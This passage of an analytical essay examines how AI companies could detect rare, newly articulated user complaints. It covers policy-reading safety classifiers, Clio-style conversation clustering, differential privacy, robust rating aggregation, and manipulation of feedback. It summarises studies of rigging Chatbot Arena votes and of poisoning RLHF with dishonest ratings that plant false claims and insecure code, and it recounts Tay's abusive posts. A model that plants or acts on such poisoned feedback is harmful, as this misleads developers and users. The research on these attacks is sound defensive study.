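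Fixed lists also make decisions more consistent. Two members of Majumdar's team labeled the Bluesky posts independently, and their agreement reached 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They were researchers with time to discuss the rules, but they could hardly have agreed so often without shared definitions. When the team gave AI models only the names and short descriptions of the labels, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged.

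Detailed rules already burden the people who apply them. Majumdar and colleagues count about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,400 in X's, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. A reviewer with thousands of reports to get through can't weigh a new moral argument in each one.

Measurement needs stable categories. If a company changes its headings every month, nobody can tell whether hate speech is increasing, and benchmarks like AILuminate can compare chatbots only because they test each one on the same hazards. Adding more headings would not solve the problem of complaints that fit none of them. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that AIR-Bench, a benchmark based on real-world policies, divides harm into 314 categories and still can't handle a risk that nobody foresaw. With so many headings, forty similar complaints could also be split into even smaller groups.

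These are good reasons to have a list, but they don't justify recording every unmatched complaint as "no violation". That verdict can mean either that the complaint is unfounded or that no rule addresses it. The labels in Majumdar's benchmark include "other-unsafe", which lets a reviewer mark a post as harmful without deciding what kind of harm it is. A company could add the same option and still judge all other reports by fixed rules. If reviewers used it for even half of the forty complaints, those twenty would be recorded in one place. But the option depends on reviewers sensing that something is wrong, and in 1974 many would not have.

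### Classifiers that read a written policy

Software now does much of the sorting. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labeled as safe or unsafe, and is not given the policy behind the labels. To add a category, a company has to collect new examples and train the classifier again. This favors common harms, because a harm that produces forty complaints a month can't supply thousands of examples. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) notes that new policies generally start with little labeled data.

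OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two free models that instead judge text against a written policy supplied with it. The models reason about how the policy applies and return a verdict with their reasoning. A company can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI recommends the method for new or changing harms and for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier. It uses a similar tool internally, called Safety Reasoner, and in some launches has used up to 16 percent of its total computing for safety reasoning.

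OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that such a policy include instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not violate it, and four to six short examples of borderline cases. The best length seems to be 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about a page. The guide also advises against vague words such as "usually" and recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person.

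Someone could have written that page soon after the speak-out in Ithaca. It might have defined sexual harassment much as Lin Farley later did in her book, then given examples of advice that leaves the woman to manage the problem and advice that treats it as a wrong done to her at work. A year earlier, hardly anyone could have written the definition. OpenAI acknowledges that its classifiers "depend on clear definitions" and calls writing good policies for teenagers one of the biggest challenges developers face.

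The models also make mistakes. In OpenAI's own test, the larger one matched the correct labels 46.3 percent of the time, compared with 43.2 percent for GPT‑5, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. The test is strict because the model has to judge a text correctly under several policies at once. If a model is right 90 percent of the time on each of ten policies, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only 35 percent of the time. OpenAI found that each additional policy slightly reduces accuracy, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

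Some models often fail to adjust when the policy changes. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took messages that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard‑8B, a model built to read policies, changed its verdict in only 36 percent of cases. Qwen3‑4B, a smaller general-purpose model, did so in 64 percent, and in 82 percent when it reasoned first. A model that keeps flagging a message after the rule is gone is relying on what it learned in training, and might also ignore a newly added rule. Majumdar and colleagues found a similar problem with Llama Guard, a safety model that Meta trained on a fixed list of harms. It did much worse on Bluesky's posts than the general model it was based on, and giving it Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap.

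Policy-reading models are slow, so OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to select the content worth examining. These classifiers have learned the existing categories, so they may miss content that only a new policy covers. If the company of 1974 had a classifier for violence, self-harm and sexual material, it would probably miss a reply that politely advised a woman to avoid her supervisor, and the policy-reading model would never apply the new policy to that reply.

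Other systems use decided cases instead of a definition. *Case as Judge* (2026) keeps an editable library of labeled posts, finds the ones most similar to a new post, and classifies it by a vote over their labels. This could suit a wrong that people recognize before they can define it, as the women in Farley's class did. But someone must still decide the first case, and adding one new precedent could fail to change the result if reviewers had found no violation in dozens of older ones. Majumdar and colleagues found that models did about as well with past decisions as with written rules, but commercial models cost roughly three times as much to run with past decisions.

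Software can help write the policy. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a short human description of a subject, searches the web and drafts a full set of rules. In several subject areas, the drafts worked about as well as sections written by experts. But a person has to name the subject first, and the search is only useful if other people have already written about it. In the spring of 1975, a search for "sexual harassment" would have found little more than a press release and some publicity for a meeting.

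With these tools, a company that keeps the text of its users' reports can apply a new policy to old ones, including those it closed as "no violation". Majumdar's team spent between $17 and $63 to have a commercial model judge 4,000 posts. At that rate, rechecking a month's 200,000 reports would cost roughly $850 to $3,150. With the same tools, an employee who had read Farley's book in 1978 could have written a page of policy and used it to find most of the forty complaints, which were split among four headings. The third premise is therefore true of a complaint when it first arrives, but the misfiling need not be permanent. The employee would still have learned what to look for from Farley, since nothing in the monthly statistics gave a reason to search.

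## Detecting a rare complaint in a large body of usage data

In 1974, the company's monthly statistics showed nothing that would justify searching its old reports. According to the argument's fourth premise, this is normal, because a few complaints can seldom be distinguished from chance. The size a pattern must reach to stand out can be calculated.

Suppose a company runs an A/B test on a new version of its chatbot that has begun to wrong a small group of users. One rated reply in 10,000 turns from approval to disapproval, and the disapproval rate rises from 10.00 to 10.01 percent. A common rule of thumb gives the number of ratings the company needs in each group to notice:

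n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the disapproval rate and d is the difference in that rate between the versions. The 16 comes from two conventional choices: a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where there is none (the significance level) and an 80 percent chance of noticing a real one (the power of the test). With p at 0.1 and d at 0.0001, each group needs 144 million ratings. If users rated 0.6 percent of turns, as the Google programmers did, each group would have to receive 24 billion replies.

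A tiny percentage of users can still be many people. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. One in 10,000 of them is 120,000 people, about as many as signed the 2013 petition over rape threats on Twitter.

### Testing the right conversations

The company needs far fewer ratings if it looks only at the conversations where the fault occurs. In the table, all the changed ratings are from those conversations.

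| Slice of all ratings | Disapproval in the slice | Ratings needed from the slice, per group | Ratings of all kinds, per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10.00% → 10.01% | 144 million | 144 million |
| 1 in 10 | 10.0% → 10.1% | 1.4 million | 14 million |
| 1 in 100 | 10% → 11% | 15,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 500 | 10% → 15% | 700 | 350,000 |

Examining a tenth of the ratings makes the difference ten times as large. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting it within that tenth takes only about a hundredth as many ratings.

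If the company doesn't know which slice to examine, it could divide its conversations into 500 topics of equal size and test them all. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about 25 topics would appear to have changed by chance alone. Lowering the risk of a false alarm to 1 in 10,000 for each topic solves this, but raises the 16 in the formula to about 45. Each topic then needs about 2,000 ratings per group, or a million per group for all 500. That is a lot for a launch test, but less than a hundredth of 144 million.

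This is a good reply to the fourth premise, provided the list of topics keeps the affected conversations under one topic. A list from 1974 might have put one woman's question under employment law, another's under stress and a third's under marriage. If the affected ratings were spread evenly over five topics, disapproval in each would rise by one point instead of five, and the company would need about 21 million ratings per group.

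An A/B test also cannot detect a fault that both versions share, however many ratings the company collects, because it only measures differences between them. The assistant of 1974 had presumably given women the same advice about their supervisors since its launch. To notice a fault that old, the company would need another way to estimate how many complaints to expect, or a way to find complaints without comparing versions.

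### Clio and the search for problems nobody listed

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations with Claude without a predefined list of topics. The system works in four main steps.

1. **Extracting features.** A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted. It replies in at most two sentences and has instructions to omit names and other identifying details.
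2. **Clustering.** A second model turns each answer into 768 numbers, in such a way that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm known as k-means then groups the answers around a chosen number of centers, sometimes many thousands.
3. **Summarizing.** A larger model reads 50 answers from a cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a short title and a two-sentence description of what sets the cluster apart.
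4. **Auditing.** A model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy and on a map, where an analyst can browse them. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations, so the company of 1974 could have processed a month's 200,000 reports this way for less than $100. If the system had summarized what each user objected to, the forty women's objections might well have been similar enough to form one cluster, even though the women had filed their complaints under four headings.

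Clio did well on common subjects in its published tests. The team had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 broad subjects, and Clio assigned 94 percent of them to the right subject, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it assigned 84 percent correctly. Staff also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and judged 96 percent accurate. Most of the errors were in summaries of long conversations about several things, which left out some of the user's requests.

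These figures are weak evidence of how well Clio detects rare complaints. The tests used 20 topics, all chosen in advance, with an average of nearly a thousand conversations each. They also measured whether Clio could identify a conversation's topic, whereas the forty women's conversations differed from many others only in what was wrong with the reply. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) cautions that the accuracy figures do not apply to questions about the model's behavior or the user's feelings.

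The results therefore depend heavily on the question. If the system asked only what users wanted, it would group the forty women with everyone else who had asked about a difficult supervisor, and would probably describe the group as seeking workplace advice. Asking what was wrong with each reply would instead produce false complaints. Anthropic warns that Claude, when asked to find fault with a conversation, will do so even if nothing is worth mentioning, and that the resulting clusters overstate how often things go wrong. It recommends letting the model answer that nothing is notable. That option would remove many false complaints, but a model that shared the assumptions of 1974 might also choose it for the forty real ones.

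### From Clio to Anthropic Insights

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a trial in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. This matters for the fourth premise because outside groups may ask questions the company has not thought of. The Stanford group studied where collaboration between people and Claude breaks down, and found that friction was common and often useful because it led people to clarify what they wanted. A simple count of frustrated users would combine these people with those whom a reply had wronged.

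The outside researchers saw only descriptions and totals. A badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and Anthropic admits that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's own staff refine their questions over weeks. The outside groups had to practice on WildChat, a public collection of chats, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on real Claude conversations.

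Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) uses a newer system, which samples some conversations every day, to study daily and hourly patterns. Regular sampling could help analysts notice a newly articulated wrong, because a small cluster of complaints that doubles every month attracts attention sooner than one that stays the same size. In the weeks after the speak-out in Ithaca, an analyst might have seen complaints that used the new phrase grow in this way, if the clusters had been large enough to detect.

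### Why small clusters disappear

Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, such thresholds help ensure that the results reveal nothing about individuals or small groups of customers. Tamkin and colleagues count a detail as private if it could identify a village of 100 people or a business with 15.

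*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a paper critical of Clio's privacy protections, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a cluster small enough to remove. This number is illustrative, not Anthropic's published setting. With that threshold, a pattern would have to occur in at least 1 in 5,000 conversations to be kept in a sample of 250,000. In a sample of a million, the size Tamkin and colleagues used for their survey of Claude's uses, 1 in 20,000 would be enough. A wrong that occurred in 1 in 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times in the smaller sample and be removed, but about 100 times in the larger one and be kept.

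The forty women's reports would fall short of a minimum of 50 in one month and pass it in two. But if the same forty women wrote every month, they would never reach a minimum of 50 accounts. A large enough sample would bring a group of 120,000 people above that minimum, but not a group of forty.

Even if there are enough complaints to exceed the minimum cluster size, the analyst may not see them as one cluster. Anthropic notes that k-means can split one subject over several clusters because the model described it in different ways, and that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to release. The forty complaints could then end up in a larger cluster about unhelpful career advice, whose description might not mention them.

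Anthropic has good reasons for caution, and they are strongest on the subjects where people are most likely to have been wronged. It notes in an appendix that narrowing a cluster to twenty people who like swimming matters much less than narrowing it to twenty who want to end a relationship. Women whose supervisors touch them would need at least as much protection as the second group. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums "substantially" in future studies, after outside testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, though they could not identify any user. Higher minimums would make small groups harder to see.

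When looking for misuse, Tamkin and colleagues turn off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy audit, restrict the results to a few authorized staff, and let those staff trace a cluster back to accounts. Anthropic searched this way for unforeseen problems both before the 2024 US elections and after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer that October. The minimum size therefore restricts who may see a small cluster, and a company could lift it in the same way to look for wrongs done by its own product. Clio would still miss a complaint that appears only once, since Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

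### The limit that differential privacy sets

Clio's privacy protections depend on language models following instructions, which nobody can guarantee. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. A system is differentially private with parameter epsilon (ε) if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of exp(ε). A small ε means strong privacy, because any output would be nearly as likely without that record.

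The same guarantee limits how much a group can achieve. Removing k records one after another applies the bound k times, so

P(output with the group) ≤ exp(kε) × P(output without the group)

Suppose that a system would warn its operators about its advice on supervisors with a probability of 1 percent if the forty women had never written, and that each of them wrote once. With ε at 0.01, their forty complaints could raise that probability to at most 1.5 percent. No cleverer software could do better, because any system that did would break its promise to each of the women. With ε at 0.1 the limit is about 55 percent, and with ε at 1 the formula no longer sets any limit. (Many systems also allow a tiny extra probability, which this formula leaves out.)

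*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a counterpart to Clio with this type of guarantee. The system finds cluster centers by a private method, adds random noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size falls below a threshold. In the remaining clusters, a language model assigns each sampled conversation up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each cluster's description from only the most frequent keywords.

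Liu and colleagues tested the system on public chats and measured how many of the topics in non-private summaries it still covered. As they tightened the privacy settings from loosest to strictest, coverage fell from 72 percent to 8 percent and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The first step alone cut the number of clusters by 11 percent and topic coverage by 36 percent. They suspect that the method systematically leaves out certain types of conversation, but they couldn't identify which types from their evaluation.

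Liu and colleagues blame this loss mainly on the private clustering method, which finds fewer usable centers as privacy tightens and puts many of them in poor positions. The group bound does not explain the loss, because even the strictest setting had a total ε of at least 4, at which the bound would let a single conversation raise a probability from 1 percent to 55 percent. The noise in the cluster sizes would not hide forty people either, since its standard deviation was only about 1.4 conversations. Liu and colleagues consider some loss inherent in this kind of privacy, but hope that better methods could preserve more of what minorities talk about.

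Language models that compared the two sets of summaries preferred the private ones in 62 to 70 percent of cases, perhaps because those were more concise. At the strictest setting, which left 8 percent of topics, the models still preferred the private summaries in 64 percent of cases. A developer who judged the system by the average quality of its summaries would have had no reason to suspect that most topics were missing.

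The keyword list causes another problem for new concepts. In early 1975 it might have included "supervisor" and "job" but was very unlikely to include "sexual harassment", so the description of the women's cluster could not have used the term. Liu and colleagues leave updating the keywords for emerging topics to future work. They also note that their privacy guarantee covers single conversations, although one user may have many. Covering each user's whole history would protect a woman who wrote every week, but at the same ε it would also reduce how much her repeated messages could affect the results.

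### How drug regulators use a few reports

Drug regulators have long had to find rare harms among many complaints, and they don't wait for millions of reports. In December 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that he had seen severe malformations in almost 20 percent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, compared with a usual rate of about 1.5 percent for birth defects of any kind. He asked whether other doctors had noticed the same. A few cases justified the question because so few would have been expected by chance. After the thalidomide disaster, governments set up systems for doctors, and later patients, to report suspected reactions.

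Regulators can't calculate a rate from these reports, since people who took a drug without trouble don't write in. They compare proportions instead. If 8 of 400 reports about one drug mention liver failure (2 percent), and 1,000 of 200,000 reports about all other drugs do (0.5 percent), the proportional reporting ratio is 2/0.5, or 4. One widely used rule flags a combination of drug and reaction when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a standard statistical test suggests that the excess is not due to chance. Staff then read the flagged cases, since a flag doesn't establish that the drug caused the reaction.

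This method could have picked up the forty complaints of 1974 even though the company had misfiled them. Suppose the company had also recorded what each reported conversation was about, and the forty were the only reports about supervisors who touch their staff. Based on all the month's reports, the company would expect three of the forty under "sexual content" and one under "other". It would find nine and five, and both would meet the rule. But reports made for ordinary reasons can hide the complaint. If another 160 users had reported conversations on the same subject for such reasons, the ratios would drop to 1.4 and 1.8, and neither would be flagged.

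A new type of reaction still needs a code before anyone can count it. Regulators use a shared medical dictionary called MedDRA, and if it has no term for what a patient describes, the person entering the report must choose the nearest one or several. Reports of the same reaction can then be split across different codes, as the women's were. The system limits the damage by keeping the original description along with the code and by letting users request new terms, which the dictionary's maintainers consider for twice-yearly updates. Thalidomide's effects were easier to classify because doctors already had a name for the condition of babies born with shortened limbs.

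A good drug report also includes when the reaction began, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and, in some cases, whether it returned when the patient took the drug again. Deliberately repeating a harmful exposure is often unethical in medicine, but a chatbot company can do the equivalent in minutes. An engineer could take the question from one woman's message, put it to the assistant a hundred times and count how often it told her to avoid her supervisor. The engineer could thus learn from one detailed complaint how common the reply was, without counting complaints. The engineer would still have to decide whether the reply was wrong, because repeating the question would not settle that.

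Recent proposals for reporting AI harms also rely on detailed cases. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard reports for flaws in general-purpose AI and a way to send them to every affected developer. They drew on software security, where a single report can be enough if engineers can reproduce the fault. The same year, California passed a law requiring a state office to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and the public. The law defines these incidents mainly by deaths, injuries and the risk of catastrophe, so the forty women's complaint would not have fit any category.

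### Which losses a company could avoid

The fourth premise is nearly a mathematical fact for a pooled score. A change in one rating in 10,000 is too small to detect in any launch test of ordinary size, and a fault that both versions share doesn't affect the comparison. A strong enough guarantee of differential privacy also prevents any software from clearly detecting a complaint from forty people. But the premise was also meant to cover counts of written complaints, where most of the losses result from settings that a company chose. The company decides how many conversations to sample and for how long, what to ask about them, how small a cluster its staff may see, and whether to keep the text.

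Lower thresholds require more staff time. If the company of 1974 grouped its 200,000 monthly reports into clusters averaging 100, an analyst would have 2,000 descriptions to read, which would take about 17 hours at half a minute each. Clusters averaging 20 would produce 10,000 descriptions and 83 hours of reading, or roughly two weeks' work for one person. Investigating the false leads would take longer, but a company with millions of users could afford it. Privacy is a stronger reason for high thresholds when outsiders will see the results than when a few authorized employees read complaints that users sent to the company.

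Forty well-described complaints are therefore enough for a company to detect. Their number is too small to prove anything, so a company that investigates them does so because of their content. It would also have to read any fake complaints that one person had written from forty accounts to imitate them.

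## Sensitivity to a few voices and exposure to coordinated manipulation

An employee could read forty fake complaints in perhaps half an hour, but those complaints could do much more damage if the company had programmed its assistant to change whenever forty arrived. The argument's fifth premise is that a company can't make a system sensitive to forty sincere users without the risk that fake complaints will change it too.

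A rule that only counts complaints can't respond to a sincere minority without also responding to someone who fakes the same number of complaints. Suppose that a program receives only the number of complaints under each heading, and changes the assistant's advice once a heading gains 1,000 complaints. The number rises by 1,000 whether 1,000 women sincerely object to the advice or one person sends the same complaint from 1,000 accounts, so the program must produce the same output in both cases. Social choice theorists call a voting rule anonymous when the result doesn't depend on who cast which vote. They usually consider anonymity a virtue, and An and Du describe networks whose designers build it into the structure. But an anonymous rule can't give sincere voters more weight than fake ones.

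The proof applies to much more than voting. For instance, a privacy guarantee that limits how far forty women can change a system's output limits forty fake accounts to the same extent. The proof doesn't show that anyone would send 1,000 fake complaints, or that a company has to rely on the number of complaints alone.

Coordination is also a poor sign of insincerity. If the 275 women at the Ithaca speak-out had all written to the company that week, using the phrase they had just learned, software that looks for bursts of similar messages would probably have flagged them. They would have been acting together to influence a system, which is what coordinated manipulation means, but their complaints would have been sincere. People often come up with a name for a wrong together, so early complaints about it can resemble a campaign.

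### Means, medians and trimmed means

A company can combine ratings with a rule whose result a small group cannot change. Suppose 10,000 users rate a reply from 0 to 10, and one group gives it a 0 while everyone else gives it an 8. The table shows three ways to combine the ratings. The median is the middle rating when they are sorted, and the trimmed mean is the average after dropping the lowest and highest 5 percent.

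| Users who give a 0 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8 |
| 200 | 7.84 | 8.00 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 7.20 | 7.56 | 8 |
| 4,900 | 4.08 | 4.09 | 8 |
| 5,100 | 3.92 | 3.91 | 0 |

The mean falls with every additional zero. The trimmed mean stays at 8 until the group exceeds 500 users, and the median stays there until the group exceeds half of all users. Statisticians call this limit the breakdown point, the share of bad data a method can tolerate before its result becomes worthless. A company worried about fake accounts would choose the median, but then 200 sincere users couldn't move the result either.

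More sophisticated statistics can't remove this dilemma. If the 200 zeros are sincere, the users' true average opinion is 7.84. If they are fake, the real users' average is 8. The data are identical, so the company must report the same number in both cases, and in one of them it will be wrong by at least 0.08. In general, if the disputed group makes up a share δ of the ratings and rates the reply a points lower than everyone else, the unavoidable error is at least δa/2. Let ζ² be the variance of opinion when the group is sincere, which equals δ(1 − δ)a². For a small group, this gives

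squared error ≥ δζ²/4, approximately

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved a bound of the same form for machine learning in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020). In their setting, many participants train one model together on different data, and some of them, called Byzantine, may send anything. No method can guarantee a squared error below a constant multiple of δζ². If honest people all agreed, ζ would be zero and the company could safely discard any outlier. When honest people disagree more, a dishonest group can more easily pass off its feedback as honest opinion.

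The paper's technique, bucketing, sorts participants into random groups of s members, averages the inputs in each group and applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the averages. This reduces the expected squared differences between honest participants' inputs by a factor of s. But one dishonest participant can corrupt a group's average, so the share of corrupted averages can be s times the share of dishonest participants. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) criticizes the method for this and adds that the reduction in differences is not guaranteed in every round of training.

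With buckets of 10, about 82 percent contain none of the 200 zeros, so the median of the bucket averages is still 8. With buckets of 50, a typical bucket contains one zero and the median is 7.84, the same as the plain mean. If the buckets are large enough for 200 sincere users to affect the result, 200 fake accounts can affect it just as much.

### Rules that make honesty pay

Real users can also distort the result by exaggerating. The standard reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, which can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, shows that under any voting rule that leaves nothing to chance and lets at least three outcomes win, either one fixed person always decides or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting.

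With only two outcomes, a majority vote is safe from such tactics, but the 2 percent lose. Random dictatorship is also safe because it relies on chance.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the theorem to calculate how much average benefit RLHF can lose by removing raters' incentive to misreport. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. With k raters, any strategyproof method can in the worst case deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, even with unlimited data.

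Suppose that each of 100 raters has a favorite reply, worth 1 to that rater and 0 to everyone else, and that a compromise reply is worth 0.9 to all of them. A method that follows one rater, chosen in advance or at random, produces an average benefit of 0.01, while the compromise would produce 0.9. Methods that aren't strategyproof carry a different risk, because raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. Researchers have proved that a single strategic rater can make a model trained with one recent method almost arbitrarily bad. They have also shown that raters can strategically misreport under MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group.

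Their partial remedy estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median across raters, and allows cautiously for uncertainty. Under further assumptions, raters gain little by lying, and the result approaches the best possible one as the number of raters and comparisons grows. The median again limits any small group's influence. The method also requires knowing which person made each comparison, because someone posing as a hundred raters would be counted a hundred times in the median.

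These are worst-case results. They don't show that ordinary users plan their clicks, and most people who give a thumbs-down are probably just annoyed.

### How few votes can change a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how much these rankings depend on a few votes. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. The table lists how many removals were enough to change which model ranked first.

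| Ranking | Votes or games | Removals needed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human votes) | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (human experts) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes separated two versions of GPT‑4 that were nearly tied, so their order mattered little. The researchers also chose those votes after the fact because they had the largest effect, and removing two at random would almost certainly have left the order unchanged. They attribute MT-bench's stability to its expert judges and carefully designed questions. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the gaps between them may be wider.

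In both of the decisive votes, the version of GPT‑4 then in second place lost to a model ranked below fortieth. Such an upset moves the scores more than an expected result. Huang and colleagues used a model as a judge, and it classified both votes as atypical of what users prefer. A company that discarded atypical votes could also lose those cast by a person with an unusual moral objection. The researchers suggest inspecting the influential votes, which is easy when there are only two.

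Other studies have simulated deliberate manipulation. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that an attacker could have pushed the top model into second place with 557 votes, or raised the fifth-ranked model to first with 3,127. The attacker would have had to take part in about 35,000 comparisons for the first change and about 206,000 for the second. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) finds, in simulations on 1.7 million past votes, that hundreds of rigged votes could improve a model's rank. In one run, about 27,000 rigged votes raised a model by 15 places, while the same number of ordinary votes raised it by one.

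Neither team ran its attack on the live website, and as of January 2025 Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempt. They already limited how often a person can vote and were adding login and tests to screen out bots. The researchers who worked with them judged that such defenses substantially raise the cost of an attack.

A developer's own A/B test is less exposed to coordinated manipulation because an attacker can't choose to be in it. But if two candidate models are nearly tied, a small organized group that uses the product heavily could still decide which one launches.

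### False feedback in training

Changing what a model says is harder than changing its rank. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone who can only write prompts and click thumbs up or down could teach a model false claims or bad habits that would then affect all its users. They trained Zephyr‑7B, a small open model, on a mix of dishonest ratings and ordinary ones from a public dataset.

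| What the false ratings promoted | Test | Dishonest ratings | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | Multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 65%, up from 5% |
| False financial news | Multiple choice | 100 added to 10,000 others | 73%, up from 34% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| Invented facts | Open-ended | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at such tests would not have noticed the manipulation. Its success depended mainly on the number of dishonest ratings and much less on their share of the total. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the dishonest ratings all pushed the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ratings, which were about other subjects, did little to counteract them.

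If they are right, a small group of sincere users who consistently rate the same kind of reply could also affect the model, despite millions of ratings on other subjects. Averaging would cancel out their ratings only if other users rated similar replies the opposite way. The experiment therefore weakens the second premise and supports the fifth.

But the effect was much smaller in open-ended conversation, which is how people use chatbots. There, the model's answers about the invented animal and the financial news mostly reflected its earlier training, unless there were very many dishonest ratings. Insecure code was the exception, perhaps because the model could already write it and only had to do so more often. The attack was also weaker with another training method, which produced bad answers in 11 percent of multiple-choice tests and 5 percent of open-ended ones. The researchers could not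 test the safeguards of commercial systems.

Theoretical results differ on how many false ratings an attacker needs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds false comparisons may need a large number of them to mislead a model, and another result in which it is enough to reverse a small, carefully chosen set of existing comparisons. The first, more reassuring result fits ordinary users better, because they can add ratings but can't reverse other people's.

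### Campaigns against live systems

The leaderboard and training results come from simulations, but organized groups have also interfered with live products. On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from its conversations with users. Microsoft withdrew it within a day, after it posted racist and other abusive messages, and blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of users. Some of the worst posts only repeated users' words, so it is unclear how much Tay had learned. Tay is still the standard example of a system that reacted to a few people without being able to judge their intentions.

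False reporting has a longer history, including the white supremacists' campaign against feminists on Twitter. In December 2021, Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that tried to get government critics thrown off Facebook. The people behind it had sent hundreds of false complaints about some targets and thousands about others. Meta described most of the network's accounts as authentic accounts or duplicates of authentic accounts.

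In these cases, the manipulators wanted to silence someone. The fifth premise is about false alarms, but the same tactics can also suppress a true complaint. A group that disliked the women's objection could praise the usual advice in large numbers, or report the women for abuse.

### What a company can add to the count

The anonymity proof assumes that the company has only counts. The company could collect other information that distinguishes sincere users from fake ones, but each additional requirement would make reporting harder for some users.

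Verifying identity stops one person from posing as forty, but it doesn't prevent real people from agreeing to lie, so it would have stopped only the duplicates in the Vietnamese network. It would also exclude users who have no identity papers and deter people with reason to fear exposure. For example, a woman whose supervisor is touching her may not want to attach her legal name to a complaint about it. A company could confirm that each report comes from a different person without storing who that person is, but she would have to trust the company not to keep her name.

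Charging for each report discourages bulk submissions. If each report requires a 50-cent deposit, 1,000 fake reports cost $500, while a sincere user pays 50 cents. This would deter a prankster but not a business or government with more than $500 to gain. It could also deter sincere users, since each pays alone for an improvement that would benefit everyone. Refunding the deposit only when the company upholds a report would put people who report a newly articulated wrong at a disadvantage, because reviewers are most likely to reject complaints they don't recognize. Making reports take longer to file has similar effects, and is hardest on people with little spare time.

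When users give written reasons, the company can assess those reasons and rely less on the users' sincerity. If an engineer can reproduce a fault described in a report, the fault exists no matter who sent the report or how many accounts they used. Repeating a bad argument doesn't make it more convincing. Sincerity then matters mainly for claims that nobody can check from the text, such as how many people have suffered. But this approach excludes the people with whom the argument began, who know that something is wrong but can't yet explain it. It also disadvantages people who write poorly or in a language the reviewers can't read. And because language models can produce many different, fluent complaints, good prose is no longer evidence that a person made an effort.

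With random panels, the people who complain don't choose who judges their complaint. Suppose a company with 10 million users invites 200 of them at random to consider a complaint. If one person controls 1,000 accounts, 98 percent of panels will include none of them. Unfortunately, the same is true of 1,000 sincere users who share an objection. In 1974 most panelists would have found the usual advice reasonable, at least to begin with. A panel could therefore have helped the women only if they could explain their reasons to it, as the women in Lin Farley's class explained theirs to each other.

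### Agreement across opposed groups

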